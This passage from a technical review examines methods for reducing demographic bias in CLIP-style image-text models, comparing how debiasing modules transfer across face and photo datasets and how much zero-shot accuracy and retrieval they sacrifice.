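The results for race followed a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that modules trained on FairFace reduced race MaxSkew on UTKFace by 34%, 35%, 16% and 6% with the four encoders, about as much as on FairFace. Modules trained on UTKFace reduced it by 1% to 13% on both datasets with three of the four encoders. With ViT-H/14, the module lowered race MaxSkew on UTKFace from 0.548 to 0.415 but raised it on FairFace from 0.538 to 0.761. If all seven FairFace races have equal targets, the share of results from the most over-represented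 race rose from about 24% to 31%. This module had the largest reduction of the four on UTKFace, so a test on that dataset alone would have made it look the best.

For age, the reductions on the face datasets were mostly small. All four modules trained on FairFace left age MaxSkew on that dataset within 1% of its original value, so there was nothing to transfer to FACET.

### Is FACET as bad as it looks?

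The 7% reduction on FACET corresponds to a transfer ratio of only 0.11. The ratio may be low partly because of how the score treats the mix of people in the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues set equal shares of men and women as the target for every collection. If 75% of the people in a collection are men, even a search that ignores gender will score about ln(0.75/0.5), or 0.41, and a module could score lower only by favouring women.

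Zhang and colleagues do not give the gender mix of their FACET sample, but the scores suggest that it is uneven. Unmodified CLIP's gender MaxSkew ranged from 0.138 to 0.218 across the four encoders on FairFace, but only from 0.478 to 0.487 on FACET. Encoders that differ this much on FairFace would probably not agree so closely on FACET unless something else, such as the mix of people, largely determined the score.

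The sample's gender mix could change the conclusion. If the sample were 75% men, the module's reduction from 0.478 to 0.446 would be 44% of the largest possible reduction (0.032 out of 0.073). If the sample were evenly split, it would be 7%. A transfer test should therefore use each collection's own gender mix as the target, or at least report the score of a random selection.

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* does report low gender MaxSkew on FACET, using a different method. With ViT-B/16, MaxSkew fell from 0.478 to 0.114 using labelled faces from FairFace, and to 0.053 using labelled faces from UTKFace. But the method adjusts CLIP again for each query, using the FACET pictures it is about to rank, so these results don't show that a frozen correction transfers. It also directly rewards equal shares of women and men, so it can favour women to make up for a collection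 with more men.

Even this method failed for age on FACET, where MaxSkew went from 0.744 to 0.742. The paper suggests that gender shows in several ways, including hair and clothing, while age depends on fine facial detail that is hard to see when a person is far away or partly hidden. This seems plausible, but the paper does not test it. One test would be to compare close-up and distant people within FACET.

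### Why removing a direction can fail on new images

Some simple geometry shows how a correction can work on one dataset and do little on another. Suppose a method has learned one direction that separates men from women in its training portraits, and removes it from every image embedding. Let a be that direction, scaled to length 1. The corrected embedding is

x′ = x − (x·a)a

Let d be the average embedding of men minus the average embedding of women in the new images, and θ the angle between d and a. After the correction, the squared length of the difference is

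‖d′‖² = ‖d‖² (1 − cos²θ)

Removing the learned direction eliminates a share cos²θ of the squared difference. If θ is 60 degrees, cos θ is 0.5 and the share is only 25%.

| Angle | Squared difference removed | Length of the difference that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0% |
| 30° | 75% | 50% |
| 45° | 50% | 71% |
| 60° | 25% | 87% |
| 80° | 3% | 98% |

The effect on a search also depends on the query t, because the correction changes the gap between men's and women's average similarity from t·d to t·d′. Suppose a is (1, 0) and d is (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. Three queries then give three different results:

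- For a query that points the same way as d, the gap falls from 1 to 0.75. In the portrait example, a 25% smaller gap would lower MaxSkew from 0.35 to 0.28.
- For a query that points along a, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0. The correction works perfectly even though most of the gender information is still there.
- For the query (−0.5, 0.87), the gap rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The part of d along a had been offsetting some of the bias, and the correction removed it.

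Bias can therefore increase on a new dataset without a programming error or a failed training run. But the geometry is a simplification, because Zhang and colleagues' module is nonlinear and also changes the text, and a learned prompt changes t instead of x.

The same geometry may explain how the per-query method could balance gender on FACET when the frozen module did not. The per-query method also starts from directions learned on labelled faces, but it uses them to estimate each person's gender, not to remove the difference between men and women. When the learned direction is 60 degrees from d, the two groups still differ along it by half the length of d. That may be enough to guess many people's gender, but removing the direction would leave 87% of the difference.

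Several things could turn the attribute direction or otherwise weaken the correction:

FairFace and UTKFace contain cropped images of faces, so a module trained on them learns how CLIP represents gender in a face. In a photograph of a whole person, clothing, posture and surroundings also carry information about gender, and the module had little or no chance to learn these cues.

Both methods were trained on few queries. Berg and colleagues trained their prompt on ten adjectives in one sentence pattern. The joint method used a single caption template with three age groups, seven races and two genders, which allows only 42 sentences for FairFace. Neither set mentions an occupation or an activity, so the debiasing isn't guaranteed to work for a query such as "a photo of a farmer". The narrow training set can't explain the drop on FACET, though, if the same test queries were used on all three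 datasets.

An uneven mix of groups in a dataset changes the score that a neutral search would get, as in the FACET example. An uneven mix in the training data can also affect the learned direction. If most of the older people in the training data are men, the average difference between men and women includes some difference in age.

**Categories and classes missing from training.** UTKFace has no separate label for Latino or Middle Eastern people, and Zhang and colleagues left out its "Others" group when they trained the module to remove race. The module therefore learned from four race categories but had to correct for seven in FairFace. This probably contributed to the weak results, though it does not explain why only ViT-H/14 became much worse. Adapters for classification have a similar limit. An adapter trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds was not trained to classify cars, so its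 better worst-group accuracy on birds does not show how it would perform on UrbanCars.

To estimate the angle, a team needs group labels for a few hundred of the new images, which it has to collect anyway to measure bias. It computes the average difference between the groups in each dataset, then the cosine between the two difference vectors. With few images, noise in the averages tends to make the angle look larger than it is. If the angle is still large with more images, adding images of the new type to the training data will probably help more than training longer on faces.

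### Do methods that use labels transfer worse?

Lian and colleagues argue that methods trained with demographic labels are very sensitive to the kind of images labeled, and that training on face datasets is why such methods do poorly on photographs of people in varied scenes. They compared several methods with ViT-L/14 on two captioned photo collections, Flickr30K and COCO. In this table of MaxSkew values, "Prompt Array" is the method of Berg and colleagues, and Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali are two versions of the text correction by Chuang and colleagues.

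| Method | Needs group labels | Flickr30K, gender | COCO, gender and skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | no | 0.203 | 0.134 |
| CLIP-clip | yes | 0.117 | 0.099 |
| FairerCLIP | yes | 0.122 | 0.102 |
| Prompt Array | yes | 0.129 | 0.128 |
| SFID | yes | 0.136 | 0.132 |
| Lian and colleagues | no | 0.118 | 0.101 |
| Orth-Proj | no | 0.141 | 0.136 |
| Orth-Cali | no | 0.143 | 0.138 |

These results do not support the claim. CLIP-clip, which needs labels, had the lowest MaxSkew on both collections, although its lead over Lian and colleagues' method is well within the reported uncertainty. All four methods that use labels scored better than both versions of the text correction, which uses none.

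The individual results for Prompt Array and SFID look more like a transfer problem. Prompt Array reduced MaxSkew by 36% on Flickr30K but by only 4% on COCO, and SFID reduced it by 33% and 1%. However, the Flickr30K test compares two groups, men and women, while the COCO test compares four combinations of gender and skin tone. A method that reduces only gender bias could do well on the first and badly on the second even if the images were of the same type. Flickr30K may also be less new to Prompt Array than COCO is, because the full version of that method trains its image-text loss on Flickr30K images.

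Both collections lie outside the face datasets, and the comparison doesn't report performance on the training domain, so it can't show how much of each reduction in bias was lost in transfer.

The classification results fit the claim better. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, SFID and FairerCLIP lowered the average equal-opportunity gap from 25.1 points to 23.9 and 24.0, about the same as most of the methods without labels. On FACET, neither method reduced the gap of 8.9 points, while four of the methods without labels, including PRISM and Lian and colleagues' method, lowered it to between 8.1 and 8.6. But these differences are under a point, with uncertainties of up to 0.5, and Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali did not help on FACET either.

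Those two methods change only the text. Prompt Array changes the input to the text encoder, and the other methods in the comparison change both images and text. Whether a method corrects the images may therefore matter as much as whether it uses labels. Lian and colleagues make a similar point when they compare the methods that need neither labels nor training.

A method that learns nothing from images can also give uneven results across datasets. Zhang and colleagues applied the text correction of Chuang and colleagues to ViT-B/16, and gender MaxSkew fell by 26% on FairFace, rose by 57% on UTKFace and fell by 4% on FACET. The correction was not trained on any image dataset, so the variation must come from the test images and how they relate to the text. Avoiding labels removes one cause of failed transfer, but the method still needs to be tested on each new dataset.

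### Repeating FairCLIP

A result should also hold when someone else trains the same method again. In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) checked this for FairCLIP, which Luo and colleagues had published a year earlier. FairCLIP retrains CLIP itself instead of adding an adapter. Alongside CLIP's usual loss, it lowers the Sinkhorn distance between each group's image-text similarity scores and those of everyone. This distance measures how far apart two distributions are.

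The main dataset has 10,000 eye scans with summaries of clinical notes, and the task is to recognise glaucoma. Bakker and colleagues tested two claims. The first was that CLIP works better for some groups than others, and that ordinary fine-tuning on the scans reduces this difference. The second was that FairCLIP improves both fairness and accuracy.

The first claim held up in part. Bakker and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with glaucoma above a random patient without it. The AUC was 80.1% for men and 73.5% for women, and 76.7% for non-Hispanic and 69.3% for Hispanic patients. It was also higher for Asian and Spanish-speaking patients than for the other groups, as Luo and colleagues had found. Fine-tuning raised the overall AUC from 76.5% to 79.0%, but the standard deviation over three runs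 was 2.9 points, so Bakker and colleagues call the evidence for an improvement weak.

The second claim did not hold up. The next table compares FairCLIP with ordinary fine-tuning on zero-shot classification, using ViT-B/16. The parity gap is the percentage-point difference between groups in how often the model predicts glaucoma. The figures are averages and standard deviations over three runs. FairCLIP was trained separately for each attribute.

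| Attribute | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, FairCLIP | AUC, ordinary | AUC, FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.8 ± 5.7 | 11.8 ± 6.8 | 70.1 ± 1.6 | 66.3 ± 1.6 |
| Gender | 3.0 ± 3.1 | 5.7 ± 1.2 | 70.1 ± 1.6 | 65.7 ± 2.0 |
| Ethnicity | 11.4 ± 4.9 | 5.5 ± 5.5 | 70.1 ± 1.6 | 65.3 ± 4.2 |
| Language | 7.4 ± 6.1 | 5.3 ± 5.0 | 70.1 ± 1.6 | 64.2 ± 1.6 |

FairCLIP's average AUC was lower for all four attributes. Its parity gap was larger for race and gender and smaller for ethnicity and language, but most of these differences are no bigger than the spread between runs. The apparent improvements for ethnicity and language are also on the most unbalanced attributes. About 96% of the patients are non-Hispanic and 97% prefer English, so the smaller groups have fewer than 100 people each in the test set of 2,000.

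FairCLIP training on race did reduce the Sinkhorn distance, as intended. For Asian patients, the distance was about 4,800 after ordinary fine-tuning and 29 after FairCLIP training, but the predictions became no fairer. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence of lower bias even on the original dataset, let alone on a new one.

Training on one attribute also had no clear advantage for that attribute. The model trained on gender had the largest gender gap of the four FairCLIP models (5.7 points, compared with 1.8 to 3.1 for the others). For race, the model trained on language had the smallest average gap (6.8 points), but with a standard deviation of 9.9. These results do not support the hope, raised by Berg and colleagues' prompt, that debiasing one attribute reliably helps with another.

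Bakker and colleagues found several differences between the published description and the code. The code computed the similarity scores differently and rescaled each group's scores. It also seemed to select the best model using the test set, which tends to inflate results. Bakker and colleagues selected models on the validation set instead, and wrote a second version that followed the description. That version matched or slightly beat ordinary fine-tuning for gender and language on most AUC measures, but was clearly less accurate for race and ethnicity.

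Finally, they applied the approach to FairFace to predict gender. They trained new models on 11,000 FairFace images, so this tests whether the training method works on a second type of data, not whether a trained model transfers. The AUC was about 98% with and without the fairness loss. The parity gap between age groups fell from 29.7 to 26.7 points when they trained for both age and race, and to 27.0 when they trained for race alone, so balancing age explicitly seems to have added little.

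Variation between runs makes small gains hard to detect. If the parity gap varies by about 6 points from run to run, it would take roughly 30 runs of each method to distinguish a 3-point difference between two methods from chance. Berg and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do not report this variation for their transfer tests. Their largest changes are probably real, but a difference of a few percent on a new dataset could easily disappear if someone retrained the same module.

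## Testing whether zero-shot ability survives

People use CLIP-style models because they can handle queries they weren't trained on. A debiased model can lose this ability even if it has a low bias score and high accuracy on the task used for debiasing. In one comparison, six of seven corrections lowered the share of successful photo searches by more than six percentage points.

### Four tests

Each of these tests can miss damage that another would detect:

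- **ImageNet accuracy.** The model sorts 50,000 pictures into 1,000 classes by comparing each picture with a sentence for every class. This detects broad damage, but nearly all the classes are animals and objects. A model that no longer understands "man" and "woman" could keep its full score.
- **Retrieval.** Recall at 5 is the share of captions whose own photograph is among the first five results. The photographs should come from a collection that the debiasing did not train on. Scores are comparable only within one collection, since a smaller collection makes the search easier.
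- **Classes absent from training.** The base-to-new test splits a dataset's classes in half, trains on one half and measures accuracy on each half separately.
- **Queries that name a gender or age.** The score is the share of results that fit the named group.

Testing whether zero-shot ability survives requires new classes, not just new images of the trained classes. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) lists results for CoOp, the prompt-tuning method described earlier. After training on ImageNet, CoOp raised average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet from 57.2% to 59.3%. But in base-to-new tests on 11 datasets, it lowered accuracy on new classes by 11 points.

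It is also worth checking that the unmodified model reproduces its published score. Bensaid and colleagues found that one popular program loads OpenAI's weights with the wrong activation function by default. This lowered zero-shot accuracy by up to 16 points and produced no error message.

### What a task adapter gives up

An adapter for Waterbirds learns from only two class sentences. In the cross-entropy loss of Zhang and Ré, the probability of "waterbird" is

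p = 1 / (1 + exp[−f̂(u)·(v̂₁ − v̂₂)/τ])

The loss therefore depends on the adapted embedding f̂(u) only through its dot product with one fixed vector, the difference between the two sentence embeddings, so it does nothing to preserve other information in f̂(u). The contrastive loss makes this worse by pulling all images of a class together. If it succeeded completely, all waterbirds would share one embedding and all landbirds another. A search for "a pelican at sunset" would then give only two distinct scores and could not rank pelicans above ducks. Real adapters probably stop well short of this, but neither loss discourages it.

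The loss is easy to undo because the encoder is frozen. A system can use the adapter for the bird question and the original embeddings for every other query. Bensaid and colleagues do this with a linear classifier instead of an adapter, so their accuracy on new classes equals the frozen model's. They tried two ways of extending the classifier to new classes, but the frozen model did better on validation data.

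But switching off the adapter brings back CLIP's original bias. The system also needs a way to select which queries should use the adapter. The base-to-new test does not measure how well it does this, because the test never mixes trained and new classes.

A module that balances the results of neutral searches cannot avoid the problem this way because it has to work on open-ended queries. Researchers therefore need to measure its effect on those queries.

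### Losses in two comparisons

Lian and colleagues measured retrieval with ViT-L/14 on two collections of captioned photographs. The last row shows results for their own correction, a formula that needs no training.

| Method | COCO, recall at 5 | COCO, recall at 10 | Flickr30K, recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 83.8% | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| SFID | 77.4% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Prompt Array | 77.2% | 86.7% | 87.2% |
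| FairerCLIP | 76.8% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| CLIP-clip | 76.1% | 85.2% | 87.7% |
| Orth-Cali | 75.2% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Orth-Proj | 74.5% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
| Closed-form correction | 81.1% | 89.0% | 90.4% |

Berg and colleagues' Prompt Array method lowered COCO recall at 5 from 83.8% to 77.2%. The share of failed searches thus rose by about two fifths, from 16.2% to 22.8%. Recall also fell on Flickr30K, where Berg and colleagues had reported a small rise with a different encoder. A method that preserves retrieval in one test may therefore not do so with another encoder or training run.

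The closed-form correction reduced bias about as much as CLIP-clip but lost much less zero-shot ability. Debiasing by that amount therefore does not require a six-point loss.

Zhang and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy after gender debiasing. They trained CLIP-clip and their own joint method on FairFace. The text projection is Chuang and colleagues' correction.

| Encoder | Unmodified | CLIP-clip | Text projection | Joint method |
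|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 68.0% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.6% | 75.3% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0% | 76.4% | 77.5% | 77.7% |

The joint method stayed within a point of the original with every encoder. CLIP-clip lost 3.8 points with ViT-B/32 but only 0.3 with ViT-B/16. When trained on UTKFace instead of FairFace, it lost 1.2 points with ViT-B/32. The size of the drop evidently depends on the encoder and training data as well as the method, so a team would need to test the exact version it plans to use.

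Retrieval tests can reveal more damage than ImageNet does. In the same ViT-B/32 comparison, *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* reports that CLIP-clip lowered recall at 5 on Flickr from 83.5% to 76.2%. The joint method also lost more on Flickr than on ImageNet. With ViT-B/16, its recall fell from 85.5% to 84.3% after gender debiasing, 84.0% after age debiasing and 83.8% after race debiasing. Zhang and colleagues describe the losses in accuracy and retrieval as less than one point, but these three losses range from 1.2 to 1.7 points.

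### Fitting to the trained classes

CoOp is the best-known example of training that improves accuracy on some classes but reduces it on others. Averaged over 11 datasets, its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 82.7% on trained classes and fell from 74.2% to 63.2% on new classes. Researchers often combine the two accuracies in a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). This is 71.7% for both CoOp and unmodified CLIP, so training produced no net gain by this measure.

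This happens because the learned vectors become part of every class sentence, including those for classes not in the training data. Training favors any change that separates the trained classes, even if it brings two other classes closer together.

The size of the loss varies by dataset. *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* (2026) reports that accuracy on new classes fell from 68.1% to 67.9% on ImageNet, but from 94.0% to 89.8% on Caltech101, a smaller set of object pictures. ImageNet provides 500 varied classes for training, which probably reduces overfitting. Debiasing runs often use only two classes or ten queries, so their risk may be greater.

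Low-rank updates to the encoders cause similar damage. *MMLoP* (2026) reports that one such method, CLIP-LoRA, scored 70.6% on new classes, compared with 74.2% for unmodified CLIP. On pictures of aircraft, accuracy on new classes fell from 36.3% to 26.0%.

In *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026) examined the conflict by training a prompt with the classification loss and a penalty for moving away from CLIP's original class embeddings, then comparing the gradients of the two. The gradients pointed in opposing directions in all eight cases, with a cosine of about −0.95 in the strongest. This is partly because training stops where the gradients of the combined losses cancel out. More usefully, they found that seven other loss designs for a single prompt improved little or not at all on adjusting the weight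 of the penalty.

### Removing content along with the attribute

A correction can also remove information that users need, which is how Lian and colleagues explain the losses of projection methods such as Orth-Proj and PRISM-mini. Suppose the embedding of "a photo of a male doctor" is c + g and that of "a photo of a female doctor" is c − g, where c represents the doctor and g the gender. A method that removes everything along these two embeddings removes c as well as g, because c is half their sum. Removing only their difference, 2g, leaves c intact.

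Even the second approach can remove legitimate content, because some words really are related to gender. If the embedding of "a beard" has a cosine of 0.5 with g, removing g takes away a quarter of its squared length.

The effect is clearest for queries that name a gender. In Lian and colleagues' Stable Diffusion 2.1 test, described earlier, Orth-Proj lowered the share of pictures with the right gender from 75.4% to 53.4%, and Orth-Cali lowered it to 56.6%. A generator that ignored the named gender and produced equal numbers of men and women would score 50%. The closed-form correction scored 74.6%.

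### Correcting only the images or only the text

Changing only the image embeddings or only the text embeddings can misalign the two. Zhang and colleagues consider this the main reason earlier debiasing methods lost accuracy.

An example with three directions shows how it can happen. The first direction represents doctors, the second represents hospital corridors and the third represents gender. The query "a photo of a doctor" is biased towards men and has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6). Photograph A shows a male doctor and has the same embedding. Photograph B shows a doctor in a corridor and has the embedding (0.85, 0.50, 0.17).

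| Correction | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Gender removed from the query | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Gender removed from the query and both photographs | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Correcting only the query puts B first, because the part of A's embedding that represents gender lowers A's score. Correcting the photographs too restores the original order.

The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from rescaling the photographs' embeddings to length 1. Without that step, removing a direction from the query alone gives exactly the same scores as removing it from both sides, because the corrected query has no component in that direction and so the direction adds nothing to the score. Correcting only the query is therefore a limited problem for a simple projection, but it could matter more for a trained module that changes the embeddings in other ways.

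The measurements give this explanation mixed support. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, the two methods that change only the text had the lowest recall on both collections. But in those by Zhang and colleagues, the text projection raised image retrieval on Flickr from 85.5% to 86.1% with ViT-B/16 and left it at 87.2% with ViT-L/14, though it lowered ImageNet accuracy and retrieval of captions from photographs.

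Adding the loss that Zhang and colleagues designed to coordinate the two corrections also had an inconsistent effect on image retrieval, which rose from 83.4% to 84.3% in gender debiasing but fell slightly for age and race. ImageNet accuracy improved by 0.2 to 0.4 points in all three cases.

### Training losses that preserve the match

The remedies below all keep the corrected model close to the original in some way. Since the original is biased, this usually weakens the correction.

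Berg and colleagues' image-text loss prevented most of the drop in ImageNet accuracy, but with it gender MaxSkew fell by 52% rather than 69%.

Lian and colleagues object that a reconstruction loss like DeAR's does not guarantee that images and text still match. They prove that the similarity between an image and a sentence can change by at most

√(2ℓ_I) + √(2ℓ_T)

where ℓ_I and ℓ_T are one minus the cosine between the original and corrected embeddings, for the image and the text. If both cosines are 0.99, which sounds very close, the limit is 0.28. In the duck example at the start, a difference of 0.02 was enough for a fairly confident prediction.

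To keep the limit at 0.02, both cosines would have to be at least 0.99995. But a correction that small could remove a gender component of length at most 0.01, which may leave most of the bias in place. The limit is a worst case, and typical changes should be much smaller. Still, retrieval needs to be tested even when the reconstruction loss is low.

### Blending with the original model

Residual blending mixes an adapter's output with the original embedding:

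u′ = (1 − α)u + α f(u)

With α = 0 the blend is the unmodified model, and with α = 1 only the adapter's output remains. If the blend is not rescaled, its similarity to any sentence is the weighted average of the original embedding's similarity and the adapter output's similarity, so the bias is averaged too. If the adapter alone completely removes the difference between men's and women's average similarity to "a smart person", half the difference remains with α = 0.5. In the earlier example where the search returns a tenth of the portraits, MaxSkew would fall from 0.35 to about 0.20 instead of 0.

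Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, applied the same idea to the weights of the whole network. Their method, WiSE-FT, first retrains CLIP on a task and then averages the old and new weights:

θ = (1 − α)θ_original + α θ_retrained

They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. For a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. With a large CLIP model retrained on ImageNet, the results were as follows:

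| Test | Original | Retrained | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| Five altered versions of ImageNet | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

The averaged model did better than the other two on both tests. However, the altered versions contain ImageNet's own classes in other forms, such as sketches and sculptures, so these results do not show whether the model kept its ability to recognise new classes.

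Zhang and Ré tested the linear version of WiSE-FT for group bias. This table gives worst-group accuracy with CLIP ResNet-50:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear probe | WiSE-FT | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.0% | 11.9% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| Waterbirds | 36.6% | 7.9% | 49.8% | 83.7% |

On CelebA, blending two models with poor worst-group accuracy produced a model with fairly good worst-group accuracy, probably because the two make mistakes on different groups. On Waterbirds, the blend did much worse than the contrastive adapter. Its accuracy of 49.8% matches the zero-shot accuracy in the paper's appendix, so the chosen blend may have been little more than the unmodified model.

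Averaging a trained model with the original does not always preserve general ability. The model that Abdel Magid and colleagues trained on synthetic photographs lost seven points on ImageNet even after equal averaging with the original. Marouf and colleagues used two existing formulas to merge a CoOp prompt with the original model, and the harmonic mean over trained and new classes fell by 5.3 and 1.1 points.

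Their own method trains two prompts together, one for the trained classes and one that stays close to the original class embeddings. The final classifier takes 20% from the first and 80% from the second. Starting from CoOp, the method reached a harmonic mean of 77.2%, compared with 76.5% for an earlier method that continues training a single prompt. Most of the benefit depends on keeping the second prompt close to the original embeddings. In a test on four datasets, removing that requirement lowered the harmonic mean from 81.8% to 78.1%, below CoOp's 79.5%.

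Marouf and colleagues say that the best proportions cannot be found from the trained classes alone. A debiasing team would likewise need to hold some queries out of training to choose α.

### Consistency constraints and results from 2025 and 2026

Consistency constraints penalise differences between the tuned model and the original during training. KgCoOp constrains the class embeddings, CoPrompt constrains the model's predictions, and PromptSRC constrains both. The next table shows average accuracy over 11 datasets with CLIP ViT-B/16. The figures for CoPrompt come from *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* and the others from Bensaid and colleagues.

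| Method | Trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| PromptSRC (2023) | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| CoPrompt (2024) | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| MMRL (2025) | 85.7% | 77.2% |
| Best without extra data (2026) | 85.9% | 79.7% |
| Best with extra data (2025) | 87.1% | 81.8% |

CoOp's 11-point loss is no longer typical. The best recent methods improve accuracy on new classes by 5 to 8 points over unmodified CLIP, perhaps because a prompt that works for some kinds of flower also works for others. The method with the 8-point gain uses text from a language model and unlabelled images. The best method without extra data is called DeAR but is unrelated to the debiasing method of the same name.

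Using a stronger model does not by itself prevent the loss of zero-shot ability. Bensaid and colleagues repeated the test with PE-Core, a newer CLIP-style model that scores 85.8% on new classes without further training. CoOp lowered this to 81.3%, while KgCoOp raised it to 86.8% and PromptSRC to 86.3%. However, PromptSRC's training collapsed in 20 runs, and 14 of these collapsed again when repeated.

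These tests measure accuracy over all images, not group bias, and a constraint that preserves CLIP's predictions can preserve its biased ones too. Marouf and colleagues use a model with a single number to explain such compromises, and a version of it applies to debiasing. Let x be the fraction of the bias that training removes, and let the combined loss be

(1 − x)² + λx²

where the first term rewards debiasing and the second rewards staying close to the original. The loss is lowest at x = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, training removes half the bias, and with λ = 3 only a quarter. Real losses are more complicated, but the conflict is the same whenever the constraint covers the biased predictions themselves. It should be weaker if the constraint uses only pictures and sentences without people.

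### Debiasing only some queries

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* avoids part of this compromise by debiasing only the queries it classifies as sensitive to bias. The method finds the best match for each query, then compares that match's similarity to the query with its average similarity to a set of demographic examples, such as "a photo of a man". If the first similarity exceeds the second by less than 0.02, the method classifies the query as sensitive and adds a reward for balanced results.

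The next table shows the effect of this decision, apparently for age debiasing with ViT-B/16. All three versions also adjust the model to better match images with text.

| Version | MaxSkew | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.604 | 70.4% |
| Debiasing for every query | 0.149 | 54.0% |
| Debiasing for selected queries | 0.151 | 70.4% |

Debiasing every query reduced ImageNet accuracy by 16 points and hardly lowered MaxSkew further. Unmodified CLIP's age MaxSkew was only 0.421, lower than the value in the first row, so improving the image-text match alone seems to have made the bias worse.

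All versions that select queries beat unmodified CLIP's 68.3% on ImageNet, but most of this gain comes from using the larger ViT-L/14 to judge the matches. With a judge the same size as the model, accuracy after gender debiasing was 68.7%.

The method is also slow. An ordinary query took 4.5 milliseconds, while a query using the method took 111 milliseconds when it was not debiased and 467 when it was. The method debiased 99.8% of the queries on FACET and only 0.1% of those on ImageNet, but these are easy to tell apart because most ImageNet pictures are not about people. A harder test would mix "a photo of a doctor" with "a photo of a female doctor", where only the first should return a balanced set of results.

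## Deciding between a trained module and a training-free correction

A training-free correction uses a formula to change embeddings, usually by finding the direction that represents an attribute and removing some or all of it. It needs no labelled images. Trained adapters are clearly more accurate on the worst-performing group when the classification task is fixed. For open-ended searches, one formula reduced bias about as much as the trained modules in the same comparison and harmed retrieval less. Switching to a different CLIP-style model may help more than either approach.

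### Finding a direction and removing it

Subtracting the embedding of "a photo of a male doctor" from that of "a photo of a female doctor" gives a direction that mostly represents gender. Full removal, used in the earlier example of transfer to new images, removes an embedding's component along this direction and rescales the result to length 1. With more than two groups, one subtracts the first group's embedding from each of the others and removes all the resulting directions.

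Orth-Proj, the simpler method of Chuang and colleagues, applies the projection formula from Project-Probe-Aggregate to text embeddings, using sentences that name the attribute, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". This also removes what the sentences for the different groups have in common, which can be a large part of the embedding. On CelebA, the sentences for hair colour had cosine similarities of 0.77 to 0.85 with the sentences for men and women. Removing a component of 0.85 from a unit-length embedding leaves a vector of length 0.53 at most. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, Orth-Proj raised worst-group accuracy only from 39.6% to 48.1%.

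Orth-Cali adds N pairs of sentences, z and z′, that should mean the same once the attribute is gone:

P = P₀ [I + (λ/N) Σ (z − z′)(z − z′)ᵀ]⁻¹

P₀ is the matrix that Orth-Proj uses, and the second factor shrinks the difference within each pair. For one pair whose embeddings are 0.5 apart, the recommended λ of 1,000 divides the component along their difference by 1 + 1,000 × 0.25, or 251, which removes almost all of it. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 74.0%. In searches, gender MaxSkew on FairFace fell from 0.206 to 0.102 with ViT-B/32, but only to 0.200 with ViT-L/14.

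RoboShot, from *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023), changes the image embeddings as well. It gives a language model the task description and asks for harmful and helpful concepts, then removes the harmful ones from the embeddings and strengthens the helpful ones. The result depends on which concepts the language model lists. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested RoboShot on pictures of men and women in 152 occupations. With ViT-B/16, RoboShot increased the average accuracy gap between the genders from 16.3 to 18.3 points. Yeo, Mao and colleagues suggest that safeguards stopped the language model from naming gender as a source of bias.

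### Removing only part of it

Lian and colleagues remove part of the attribute component, from both images and text:

1. Ask a language model to insert each group into the query, as in "a photo of a male doctor", and to write variants such as "a photo of a man doctor".
2. Average the embeddings for each group and subtract the averages to get the attribute directions.
3. Split the embedding into a part along these directions, of length p, and the rest, of length q = √(1 − p²).
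4. Shrink the first part to length α and stretch the second so that the total length is 1 again.

The recommended α is

α = [E − q√(E² − p²)] / (E² + q²), where E = p + (1 − q)/p

If p is 0.30, then q is 0.954, E is 0.454 and α is 0.116. The table compares this with the two extremes. It measures the change in the embedding as one minus the cosine between the old and new embeddings.

| Correction | Attribute component left | Cost |
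|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0 |
| Recommended | 0.116 | 0.018 |
| Full removal | 0 | 0.046 |

Lian and colleagues' formula balances the remaining component against the cost. It divides each by its largest possible value and chooses the α that makes the two fractions equal. Here both are 0.39. The fraction hardly depends on the embedding, since it is 0.38 for very small components and 0.40 for a component of 0.60. The formula therefore removes about three fifths of the attribute from every embedding.

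That is a sensible default, but it is not the only choice the mathematics allows. Without the division, the same rule would keep 0.036 instead of 0.116. Lian and colleagues describe their solution as Pareto-optimal, meaning that one cannot reduce the bias further without moving the embedding further. Their own proof shows that full removal and no correction are also Pareto-optimal.

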